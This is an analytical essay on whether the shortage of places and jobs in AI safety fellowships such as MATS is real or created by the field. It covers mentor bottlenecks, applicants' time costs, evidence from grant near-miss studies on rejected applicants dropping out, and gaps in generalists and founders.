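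A programme can also add places by using the same offices for more of the year. MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move from two cohorts a year to three. Two cohorts of the winter 2024–25 size would have trained about 150 people a year, and three of 120 fellows, the number in MATS's *Summer 2026*, would train 360. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and OpenAI started a fellowship with a stipend, computing and mentoring. Places have therefore grown quickly where organisers and funders wanted them to, but acceptance rates have stayed low because applications have grown too.

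### The case that the scarcity is real

Kidd's defence of MATS starts with the fact that its mentors are unpaid volunteers, whom Kidd calls the programme's main client. The best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants, and MATS can't make them take anyone else. If it tried, it could lose them, and Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

Kidd also expects AI to match human abilities across the board within a few years. If he is right, a slightly weaker fellow might waste some of the few hours a top researcher has left to work on the problem.

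Interviews with employers support much of this. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They described a lack of senior people to supervise juniors, even where money was available. Supervision gets worse when each senior researcher has too many people to guide, which can happen when an organisation hires too quickly. Teichman presents the results as impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS chose whom to approach. But MATS benefits when employers want more fellows, so it had little reason to exaggerate how hard they find it to take on juniors.

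The strength of Kidd's argument depends on whether the extra fellow replaces another or adds to the mentor's load. If a mentor takes the next person on the list instead of the one above, the loss is usually small, because selection barely distinguishes between them. If a mentor with time for two fellows takes a third, all three get less attention, and better selection would not help. Kane proposes research bounties as a way around mentors, but experienced people would still need to judge the results.

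The argument explains the total number of places less well. A programme that rejects nearly three quarters of its prospective mentors has some room to expand. Kidd could reply that the rejected mentors would guide fellows poorly. That may be true of many, but the cut-offs in winter 2024–25 also depended on how many fellows MATS wanted.

### The case that the field created it

Marius Hobbhahn made the best-known argument for a different arrangement in 2023, shortly after starting Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He admitted that having just founded an organisation biased him. Apollo was in the middle of its first hiring round, and he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations.

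Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as posts. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one counted people who could do so within about half a year with decent mentoring. Both were personal impressions from hiring and from seeing whom other organisations rejected. The lower figure is close to what the MATS rankings suggest for 2026. The higher one could not apply to that round, because 20 times its 126 places is more than the total number of applicants, though MATS offers far more places now than it did in 2023.

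When people said that mentors were the bottleneck, Hobbhahn replied that every senior researcher had once been junior. He argued that many fairly junior people could already mentor because they had managed others elsewhere or had good research instincts. Other potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. He thought more organisations would give both kinds of mentor a chance to supervise. He suggested that funders offer teams of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per team for a year, including salaries and computing, and accept that many would fail. Members of the failed teams would still have learned something and could join other organisations.

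Hobbhahn also argued that even if a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, it matters if others miss out, because nobody can reliably tell in advance who the exceptional people will be, and they get more done with a team. Research on selection supports the first reason. The second is harder to test, and a large team can also take up much of an exceptional researcher's time.

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the field nearly tripled from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical work. Hobbhahn had wanted it to grow tenfold every two years, which would have meant more than 12,000 people by 2025. AI companies now run their own fellowships, and several incubators help people start organisations. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, but guesses that only a few dozen organisations start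 each year and that fewer survive. Hobbhahn has since become one of the advisers who rate MATS's prospective mentors.

Money was tighter in 2023 than it is now. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, had collapsed the year before, and one of the main funds for independent researchers was short of cash. By early 2026 many of the field's leaders thought that a lack of talent limited the field more than a lack of funding. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks, reported this view in their summary of memos that attendees wrote for the event. A survey of 59 attendees is usually cited as the evidence, but it asked about risk, timelines and priorities. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had mostly invited people who already shared similar views.

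Critics and defenders of strict selection can both quote the leaders, because "talent" could mean either the people fellowships reject or the senior people who would supervise them. The leaders' answers on priorities suggest that more junior researchers were not the main need. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research when asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and it ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning were among the top choices. One respondent thought that recruiting experienced people who could lead organisations was much more important than recruiting juniors, and that most existing fellowships served as internships for AI companies.

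Funding now looks likely to grow further. Żurek thought a stock-market listing by Anthropic would probably bring far more money into AI safety than the field was ready to manage. The company's shareholders may donate some of the proceeds, although insiders usually cannot sell until some months after a listing.

Extra money would not quickly produce people who can decide how to spend it. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and some of them say that promising projects go unfunded because nobody has time to look at them. People made a similar complaint about vetting in 2019, but grantmaking teams are now growing fast. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team. Żurek guesses that funders could not grow much faster without losing quality.

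Kidd and Hobbhahn are partly talking about different lengths of time. A programme with three months to fill a cohort really is limited to the mentors who have volunteered. Over three years, funders and employers can decide how many people learn to supervise, so a shortage that lasts that long results in good part from their choices. The charge of false scarcity is fair over the longer period, but much less fair as a complaint about the staff who run a particular selection round.

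### Absorption capacity

More places would help only if fellows could find useful work afterwards. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, close to the figure from Kairos and Constellation. That is about twice the 1,100 people who, by one count, were employed in the whole field in 2025.

If the field kept growing at its average rate since 2022, about 40% a year, it would add roughly 440 posts in 2026, or one for every five fellows. The true ratio is probably less severe, because the count of 1,100 people is likely too low, people who leave create vacancies, and not every fellow will be looking for work. If the field employed 3,000 people and grew at the same rate, it would add 1,200 posts, about one for every two fellows. On either estimate, a large expansion of fellowships could shift the competition from fellowships to jobs.

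How many people an organisation can hire depends on its supervisors as well as its salary budget. Teichman found that employers short of supervisors look for people who can work independently from the start, which usually means experienced researchers. These employers are most persuaded by a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. Fellowships provide such recommendations, which gives fellows an advantage over other junior candidates, but the advantage shrinks when there are many more fellows.

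Internal rules on headcount, as well as supervision, can limit hiring. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had clear capacity to grow but that these rules prevented it. Their managers could change the rules in a budget cycle, and this is probably the clearest case of false scarcity in the job market.

AI may reduce the number of junior jobs. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than juniors do, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. They expected demand to fall over the next two to five years for juniors who carry out technical tasks, and to rise for people who choose research directions well and can direct AI systems. AI agents have improved a good deal since those interviews, so the change may come sooner. Agents can also give newcomers quick feedback on code and ideas, which would save mentors some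 time, but an employer that can give a task to an agent has less reason to hire a newcomer.

Fellowships also create some of the jobs that later fellows need. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If an extra 100 places led to even two or three new organisations that each hired ten people, those jobs would go some way towards employing the extra fellows. But founders need experience and funding, and new organisations have to find supervisors too. Żurek concludes that further research training would still be valuable if it brought in more senior people or prepared fellows for posts that employers struggle to fill, many of which are not research jobs.

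### Evidence that would settle it

Employers' hiring records could show whether jobs or able people are scarcer. The most useful records would cover how long each vacancy stays open, how often employers readvertise it, and why searches fail, with junior and senior posts counted separately. The field is short of jobs if junior research posts fill within weeks and the runners-up are nearly as good as the people hired, but short of able people if those posts stay open for months because nobody passes the work test.

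The evidence is mixed. In interviews in 2026, one organisation reported 670 applications for one special-projects post. A hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in each round who seemed qualified to advance. Yet some posts stay empty for months, and some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One organisation found that people with impressive operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. From outside, a vacancy that an employer leaves open out of caution looks the same as one for which nobody suitable applied, so the reasons for failed searches matter as much as their length.

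Researchers could collect some of this without employers' help. The 80,000 Hours job board lists many of the field's vacancies, and regular copies would show which posts stay up or reappear. Employers would have to supply the number of finalists they thought good enough, the offers candidates declined and the searches they abandoned when a budget changed. Żurek asked organisations to publish more about their hiring needs, and found almost nothing recent from policy organisations.

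A job board also misses posts that nobody advertises. An organisation whose senior staff are already supervising as many people as they can will not open another junior vacancy, however good the applicants are. Someone would have to ask the organisation how many more juniors it would hire with another supervisor, and how many with more money but no new supervisor.

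## What happens to people who are turned away

In summer 2026 MATS probably turned away at least half as many suitable people as it admitted. Rejection only delays a capable applicant who gets in somewhere a few months later, but the field may permanently lose one who gives up. Programmes publish a lot about their fellows but very little about the applicants they reject, so the best evidence on who gives up comes from outside AI safety.

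### Hours spent applying

The later stages of an application take much longer than the first form, and a few applicants have recorded their hours. One person who applied to seven programmes in the 2025–26 season spent 17.5 hours on Constellation's Astra fellowship and 22 on MATS, including 13 on questions for individual streams. The other five took between 3 and 9 hours each. The total was about 61 hours, counting a coding test shared by MATS and Astra only once, and the applications led to three offers. Another applicant tracked 31 hours on the summer 2024 round of MATS, but called this untypical because twelve mentors had asked for interviews. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant accepted by OpenAI's stream for autumn 2026 estimated 35–40 hours, more than half of it spent on 14 answers for nine streams. They thought that people with a similar background could manage with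 about 24.

All three got at least one offer, and people who record their hours are probably more thorough than most, so a lower figure of 15 hours seems a reasonable guess for the average among the 804 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026. If the other 1,399 applicants spent two hours each on the first form, applicants spent about 14,900 hours on the round, or about 118 for each of the 126 offers. The figure would be 73 hours per offer if those who reached the mentors averaged 8 hours, and 175 if they averaged 24.

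A fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours, so 126 fellows put in about 60,500. Applying therefore took about a quarter as much time as the programme itself. Most fellows continue into a funded extension, which MATS says accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend with it. With the extension included, applying took about a tenth as much time as the fellows' work.

That may be an acceptable overhead if it gives mentors a much better choice of fellows. But people who received no offer put in about 13,000 of the 14,900 hours, usually unpaid, and that total excludes the time of referees, mentors and staff. The early cut spared many applicants further work. If all 2,203 had spent 15 hours each, the total would have been about 33,000 hours, although a longer form would have put some off.

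Some of the time spent applying is useful later. Applicants can reuse answers, references and sometimes test scores at the next programme, and writing a research proposal is practice in research. A rejected applicant writes in *Honest take on AI safety programs* that reading for applications led to the idea for a blog post, and that the programmes that rejected them taught them research skills. Two hours on a form about motivation and background probably teach an applicant much less than a day on a work test.

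### Who applies again

About 26% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants (86 of 567) and 6.2% of first-timers (102 of 1,633).

The commentary attributes most of this difference to the early stages, where returning applicants had higher average scores (1.93 against 1.51), and concludes that mentors did not see the two groups very differently. The table doesn't support that conclusion. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers were on at least one mentor's list. The ratio falls from about 2.4 to 1.8, which is still a large advantage, even though the two groups' average scores at that stage were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44). Mentors evidently preferred returning applicants for reasons the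 score did not capture.

Repeat applicants may have improved, since six months or a year is long enough to finish a research project. They may also be a self-selected group, if people who came close the first time are more likely to try again than people who failed the first screen. Or they may have learned what the form and interviews call for. Practice with the form could raise the score a language model gives to written materials. It seems less likely to explain the mentors' preference, because mentors also use work tests and interviews, though someone who has interviewed before has an advantage there too.

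If returning applicants had improved between applications, the earlier rejection may have been correct, and they lost only time. If they were already good and simply persisted, MATS turned away people it could have used, and others just as good may never have reapplied. MATS cannot tell these explanations apart because its form records only whether a person has applied before. In its analysis, MATS recommends also recording which cohort they applied to and whether mentors ranked them then.

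Most earlier applicants did not come back for that round. The four cohorts before summer 2026 drew 4,812 completed applications. The returning applicants would be about one in eight of the earlier applicants if each application came from a different person, and about one in four if people applied twice on average. Those who did not return include people whom MATS accepted, people who found a job or a place elsewhere, and people who will try again later. The records don't distinguish them from people who gave up.

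### Accounts of repeated rejection

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes the several rejection letters its writer received as extremely discouraging, and says such letters can lead people to drop out of AI safety entirely. In a separate discussion, a commenter described watching experienced professionals spend months learning, networking and volunteering before they became discouraged and left for other sectors.

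Other people stop applying but stay in the field. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The writer came to think that applicants practise signalling competence when they could be acquiring it, and that this makes little sense for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. The writer now offers specific, unpaid help to existing projects. Several readers pointed out that this is possible only for people with savings or family support. One had seen people in the field press others to quit jobs or degrees when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble.

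Another person reported applying for every advertised AI safety fellowship and scholarship for at least five years without winning one. They now advise decision-makers at large technology companies, and politicians had cited their work in parliament twice in the previous year. A fellowship isn't the only way into the field. The case also suggests that selection panels can repeatedly overlook someone whom others in the field value, although a good policy adviser may not be a good candidate for a research programme.

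These accounts are not enough to estimate a rate, and they probably make persistence look more common than it is, because people who have left AI safety seldom post about it on the field's forums. When a member of one forum asked whether anyone had studied what happens to people who narrowly miss out on funding, the only direct answer came from someone describing acquaintances. Many of them worked as software engineers or lived on short-term grants while they built skills, and a couple had started master's degrees or doctorates. The answer left out anyone who had stopped engaging with AI safety.

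Nobody has published figures on how many rejected applicants leave the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyses the careers of more than 600 people, but all of them are fellowship alumni. To find out, a programme would have to contact its rejected applicants a year or two later, and many would not reply.

### Near misses for research grants

Research funders have much better records. They score applications, fund those above a line, and can follow applicants for years through later applications and publications. Reviewers' scores are not precise enough to reliably separate applicants just below the line (near misses) from those just above it (narrow winners), so luck largely decides which of them get funded. If the two groups were alike beforehand, researchers can attribute later differences between them to the funding decision. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

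Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, applied it to R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which average $1.3 million over five years. They looked at scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose proposals between 1990 and 2005 scored within five points of the line. The 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including sex, earlier publications and earlier citations.

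NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding were less likely than narrow winners to remain active, meaning to go on applying for or receiving NIH grants. The gap was 11.2 percentage points after one year and 11.8 points in the seventh. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 points. Some of those who left may have continued in research with other funding or found good jobs in industry.

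The near misses who stayed did better than the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, against 13.3% for the winners, even though they had received about $290,000 less each from the NIH. The two groups published similar numbers of papers per person. Failure may have taught the near misses something or made them work harder, or the weaker ones may have quit, which would have raised the average of those who remained. To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues removed winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still did better, and they concluded that setbacks probably improve people who persevere.

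Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni grant, worth up to €250,000, which the Dutch research council awards to recent PhDs. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) In each competition, they compared the two applicants ranked just above the funding cutoff with the two just below it. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the near misses. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in grants, not counting the Veni. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses.

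The near misses had not fallen behind in their research, as there was no jump in publications or citations between them and the winners at the funding line. But only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. They had chosen not to compete, since supplementary analyses found that the gap was not due to near misses leaving academia or moving abroad.

The published percentages suggest that near misses' lower application rate explains roughly 30% to 50% of the gap, assuming that those who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did. Winners who applied for the mid-career grant succeeded about 44% of the time, and near misses who applied succeeded 25% of the time. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of all near misses would have won, which would have closed about 30% of the gap. If winners had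 instead applied as rarely as near misses, about 18% of them would have won, which would have closed about half of it. The rest of the gap comes from winners' greater success when they applied. Reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant, or the grant may have given winners time to write better proposals.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication by the Research on Research Institute and several partners, tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Earlier winners again applied more often. In the model, 36% of funded applicants of average quality would have applied again after five years, against 29% of unfunded ones. Reviewers did not consistently give earlier winners higher scores. But the overall effect was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among applicants close to the funding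 line, 20% of winners and 18% of near misses later won another grant.

The claim that failure makes people stronger held up less well. Near misses who reapplied had better-cited work than winners who reapplied, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included people who never reapplied. One of the paper's referees thought a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, appeared to account for the whole effect.

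According to the replication, the near misses' apparent advantage comes from who chooses to reapply, and removing weak winners does not fully correct for this. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 near misses of equal ability. Sixty winners carry on, more or less at random, but only the best 40 near misses do. Removing the 20 weakest of the remaining winners leaves the best 40 out of 60, who will still be weaker on average than the best 40 out of 100. The near misses look stronger although nobody has improved. The evidence that rejection makes some able people stop is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it improves those who continue.

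### Women and reapplying

Rejection may not discourage everyone equally. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017) found in *Leaning Out* that, among executives competing for senior jobs, women were less willing than men to consider another job with an employer that had rejected them. Their first study used a British executive search firm's records on more than 10,000 people to examine whether candidates accepted an interview with a company that had turned them down. Men also became less willing after a rejection, but the effect was more than 1.5 times as strong among women, according to London Business School's *How to stop women leaning out*.

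Brands and Fernandez-Mateo used a survey and an experiment to study why women who are rejected for a job may not apply to the same company again. In the survey, executives recalled a job they had interviewed for and failed to get. Everyone who would not apply to that company again mentioned unfair treatment or an unfair decision, but this mattered more to women, according to the summary in the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Leaning out*. In the experiment, executives took on the profile of a job applicant and were told that the company had accepted or rejected them. Among women, rejection raised doubts about whether they belonged among senior executives, and these doubts made them judge the process as less fair. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo concluded that women were responding to how the employer had treated them, and rejected the common explanation that women lack confidence or avoid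 risk.

A modest difference in dropout rates can add up over several rejections. If 20% of men and 30% of women stopped applying after each rejection, 41% of the men but only 24% of the women would still be applying after four.

The senior executives in these studies differ from typical fellowship applicants in age and experience, and a search firm had approached them about jobs. But the theory applies to anyone who belongs to a minority in the group they are trying to join. It predicts that careless rejections do particular harm to such people, and fellowships do sometimes handle rejections carelessly. The person who applied to seven programmes reported that one mistakenly invited everyone to its second stage and sent rejections an hour later. Another's rejection email showed recipients who else had been rejected. MATS could check for a difference between men and women by comparing how many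 of each return after being rejected, but its analysis of returning applicants doesn't include sex.

The British study *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* suggests that women may gain more than men from winning early-career medical grants. Women who received an award later had more citations and more influence in their field than women who did not, while men and women taken together showed a gain only in later research income. If fellowships work the same way, the field could lose more by rejecting a woman who narrowly missed out than by rejecting an equally able man.

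### How far this applies to fellowships

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that some able people stop competing after a rejection. It appeared in the American, Dutch and pooled grant data and among executives, and the personal accounts from AI safety are consistent with it. The Dutch result also matters for how a programme interprets its records, because applicants who narrowly miss out can stay in the same profession and be as productive as before without ever applying again.

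The effect could be larger or smaller for fellowships. Scientists who apply for large grants have usually spent years in research and have a career to protect. Someone applying for a first fellowship may have finished only one online course and can return to an ordinary job without giving up much, which would make leaving more common. But MATS now runs three cohorts a year and many other programmes exist, so a rejected applicant may have another chance within months. Much less money is also at stake, and a rejected applicant does not lose funding for an existing laboratory.

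The grant studies compare applicants close to the cutoff, but most rejected fellowship applicants are far from it. The closest match at MATS is the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list. The studies offer little guidance about the 1,399 applicants who never reached the mentors, although some of them were probably strong too.

Judging by mentors' choices, MATS had between 63 and about 160 more suitable applicants than offers that summer. If 12% of them gave up because of the rejection, as the American figures would suggest, a rough estimate is that the field would lose 8 to 20 suitable people from a round in which MATS made 126 offers. The true number would be lower if other programmes accepted many of them, and higher if newcomers give up more easily than established scientists. It would still be far below the number of people rejected.

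Delay also matters more in AI safety than in medical research. The scientists who stayed in the NIH system had ten years to recover. If Kidd is right about how soon AI will match human abilities, a lost year is a large part of the time available.

The field may later need the people who drift away. In the discussion about applicants just below the funding bar, one commenter compared them to military reserves. If the field could take on 100 people a year and a burst of money raised that to 300, it would want many of those it had ranked 101st to 200th in earlier years. By then they would have careers elsewhere, and many would have to take a pay cut to come back. The commenter thought their decision would depend heavily on whether they still felt they belonged. Donations from Anthropic's shareholders could produce such a burst, which makes the argument more pressing now.

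### Rejection as useful information

Defenders of selection can reply that some people should stop applying, for their own sake as well as the field's, because they may be better suited to other work and may do more good there. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* says that its writer would probably have explored other careers earlier had they known how fierce the competition was. In the discussion of *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for?*, one commenter argued that most jobs that do a lot of good are probably outside organisations linked to effective altruism. Repeated rejection by a small group of employers does not show that someone cannot find such a job.

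In *Thank you for your time*, a post about job applicants' experiences, and the discussion around it, one person described asking Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, why it had turned them down. It told them that they had not been creative enough in the final interview, and that founders need to be creative. The applicant gave up on founding a charity, felt relieved, and thought the answer had helped them find a job sooner.

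One critic of the field's recruiting asked why someone already doing valuable work, such as a person with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people or a career in public health, should move into AI safety. Someone involved in fieldbuilding replied with the example of two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on risks from advanced AI. Both points can be true, but a rejection seldom tells applicants which one applies to them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* separates near misses from people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots, but many organisations send all of them the same letter.

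A rejection alone is also weak evidence about ability. If selection scores correlate at 0.4 with later performance, as in the earlier middle case, and a programme accepts the top 5% by score, its rejected applicants would on average perform only 0.04 standard deviations below the whole pool, because they make up 95% of it. The stage at which someone drops out is more informative. Under the same assumptions, the MATS figures imply that people who did not reach the mentors would perform about 0.24 standard deviations below average, while those on the waiting list would perform about 0.6 above it, so someone on the waiting list would be wrong to conclude that they aren't good enough.

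Several rejections are stronger evidence, but still not conclusive. Under these assumptions, an applicant two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2% of the pool, would have about an 18% chance of an offer from each programme that accepts 5% of applicants. If the programmes' errors were independent, that applicant would have a 37% chance of being rejected by all five programmes they tried, compared with 83% for an average applicant. In practice, programmes use similar tests and look for similar experience, so a strong applicant whom one programme overlooks is more likely to be overlooked by the others. Five form rejections give an applicant some reason to consider other work, but criticism of a particular skill from someone who has seen them use it, like the answer from Charity Entrepreneurship, is a much better reason.

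## Whom the filter favours, and whom the field then lacks

A poor candidate for a research fellowship can still be someone the field needs. AI safety organisations also hire managers, policy advisers, event organisers and recruiters, but most selective routes into the field test for research ability. In August 2025, Chris Clay argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that these tests also influence who gets the non-research jobs. Clay had completed a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying to others without success.

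### Clay's argument

Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, only three of which were for people who did not want to be researchers. Those three were also the hardest to get into, each accepting at most 2% of applicants.

According to Clay, research fellowships screen out people whose main strengths are outside research, because applicants have to show that they are exceptionally good at research and want to make a career of it. Someone at the 94th percentile for research would miss a cut-off at the 95th, but could easily be at the 99th for advocacy or government work.

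How often a research fellowship would reject strong advocates depends on how closely skill at advocacy correlates with its selection score. At a correlation of 0.4, about 27% of the best 1% of advocates would be in the top 5% by score. At 0.2, about 13% would be. Nobody has measured the correlation, but selection scores predict even research performance only moderately, so 0.2 seems closer to the truth than 0.4. In that case, a fellowship that took only the top 5% would reject most of the best advocates even if all of them applied.

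People who complete a fellowship are more likely to stay in AI safety, so they make up much of the pool when employers fill posts in policy, advocacy or management. Employers also treat a fellowship as a sign of commitment. Clay imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A went through MATS, became a researcher and then a research manager. Applicant B has an MBA from a competitive business school, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. B might give a tenth of their income to charity, write on the forum and start a local AI safety group. Yet Clay thought many employers would see A as more committed, although MATS was an ordinary step in A's career.

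Newcomers see which achievements count and compete for them. Fellowships receive thousands of applications a year, but very few people write to an organisation and offer to help with something else. Clay noted that people had called the resulting mass of rejected applicants "bycatch", the fishing term for creatures that a net catches by accident. Clay thought it crazy for such a neglected field not to use as many of these applicants as possible.

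As evidence that the field lacks other skills, Clay cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. Clay classed all of the top seven as management or communications. A commenter objected that leadership and government expertise are neither, and that the field already works hard to train people for government. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek cites a 2024 survey, probably the same one, and doubts how far it applies to AI safety, because it covered effective altruism as a whole. Clay also spoke to people who run AI safety organisations, and they largely agreed that recruiting for non-research roles mattered more at the time. But Clay called the group small and, after about 30 hours of research, had only medium confidence in the argument.

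### Can researchers learn to manage?

A commenter who had done a lot of hiring gave the best reply to Clay. If they had to choose between the two applicants on that information alone, they would take A. They had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but did not think they could give B enough technical understanding to decide which work mattered most.

A former civil servant who now does research in mathematics agreed, arguing that an organisation can teach leadership by giving someone steadily larger responsibilities but cannot support an employee through five years of studying a subject they hate. The researcher had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and every student dropped out.

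The reply is convincing for jobs where a manager chooses between research projects. It applies much less to people who deal with legislators or journalists, run a training programme or organise a conference. They need to understand why AI might be dangerous, which takes far less mathematics than judging an experiment.

The same commenter doubted that employers care as much about signs of commitment as Clay believed. They had hired four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either A or B. But they thought they might well have passed over two or three of them if the person reading the CVs had not recognised what made them stand out. Employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like, so a MATS fellow does not depend on that kind of luck. This supports Clay's view that the fellowship gives researchers an advantage, though the advantage may come more from familiarity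 than from any judgment about commitment.

### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued that one of the field's largest gaps was in competent generalists, meaning people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants, support senior leaders or start organisations. Both organisations run training programmes, and they had spoken to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months.

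They reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies also draw hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer come from people who meet the basic requirements. Kairos and Constellation counted about seven fellowships for non-researchers, compared with Clay's three, though the two counts may use different definitions. They estimated that the few places for people who want to do fieldbuilding led to only five to ten hires a year.

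A would-be researcher can follow the usual steps from an introductory course to a junior job, while a generalist typically runs a good university group and hopes that someone will hire them. Commenters on Clay's post suggested that this is partly because employers are reluctant to let beginners practise on operations, where mistakes can do an organisation real damage, whereas a weak research project usually wastes only a mentor's time.

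The basic requirements are general competence, a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Kairos and Constellation accept that an accountant or lawyer can usually do without the last two, but they think a programme manager needs them, because someone new to the field would miss opportunities that an insider would spot. Żurek has heard that employers looking for senior operations staff mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who are not committed.

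How real this shortage is depends on how long it takes to learn about the field. Kairos and Constellation say that motivated juniors can learn it fairly quickly. If they are right, some of the hundreds of rejected applicants could have qualified within months, and the shortage comes largely from a lack of training. That would be another case of false scarcity, in the jobs that fellowships don't prepare people for.

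Kairos and Constellation published their argument to announce a programme for generalists, so they had an interest in readers accepting it. Teichman's interviews for MATS, which mainly trains researchers, provide some independent support. Employers told him that they increasingly needed people who manage projects across organisations or turn technical work into policy. But the technical teams he interviewed still strongly preferred researchers who run experiments quickly. Kairos and Constellation claim only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more.

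### Founders

Kidd made a related argument in November 2025 in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He wrote that applications to MATS from prospective mentors were growing by about 50% a year, and those from prospective fellows faster still, while the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by about 25%. He thought a shortage of founders and training programmes was the main limit on growth, since a founder creates jobs for others.

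Kidd argued that the field discourages people from doing this work. Researchers often get more status and pay, and better access to offices and advisers. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed young organisations, partly for fear that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. People who worry about catastrophe also tend to be cautious, which is a drawback in a founder. Kidd acknowledged that he had founded an organisation himself and had less evidence than he would like.

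Żurek, who found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, agrees that the rewards are weak. In a company, becoming chief executive usually brings more money and prestige, but the head of an AI safety non-profit may get little more of either than a researcher does. Incubators and funders also look for credibility, which people mostly earn in research. The filter Clay described therefore affects who gets to start organisations as well as who works for them.

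Some of Kidd's readers wanted more founders but did not want to encourage beginners. One thought that new founders have nobody to defer to on very hard questions, and could not easily name a successful organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. Another worried that incubators and pitch feedback would produce yet another company testing models for dangerous abilities instead of one trying something neglected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected many young founders to end up selling AI companies the training environments they use to improve their models. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such start-ups from AI safety, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka expected many more of these start-ups within a year or two.

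### People with careers behind them

Experienced professionals could fill some of these gaps sooner than students. Employers say they lack supervisors, and these professionals have already managed people and budgets. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) is based on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare.

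Several applicants from outside the field found that organisations did not know how to assess their experience. One, who had managed digital products for about 15 years, met organisations that could not think of any way to use those skills. Another went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three organisations admitted that they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates had attended the right events, taken part in known programmes and learned the vocabulary. In a comment on the interviews, someone with more than 20 years in public health said they had repeatedly heard that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety.

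Unpaid projects also favour people with savings or a partner's income, and work tests that require several days in person are hard for anyone who needs a visa or has a job elsewhere. For seven of the professionals, carrying on no longer felt sustainable. Three had won a grant or a paid fellowship to help them change careers.

Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. The interviewers also did not separate those who had already found AI safety work from those still looking. Employers have some reason for caution, because people with impressive operational CVs did badly in the work trials, though a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. A CV seems to be a poor guide to how well someone will do the work, which is a reason to test outsiders on the work itself before asking how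 well they know the community.

### New programmes for generalists and founders

Kairos and Constellation ran the first Generator Residency in Berkeley between June and August 2026. It offered $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, and 27 people took part. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects. Two residents organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety, and another developed training for new managers after interviewing more than ten managers of AI safety staff. Others worked as chiefs of staff, or on recruitment for existing organisations.

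The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents by August 2027, 12 months after the end of the programme. Kairos (2026) has called the first cohort successful but doesn't say how many residents have found work. The projects show that the residents could organise things, which is some evidence of competence, but they don't show whether the residents would have done similar work without the programme.

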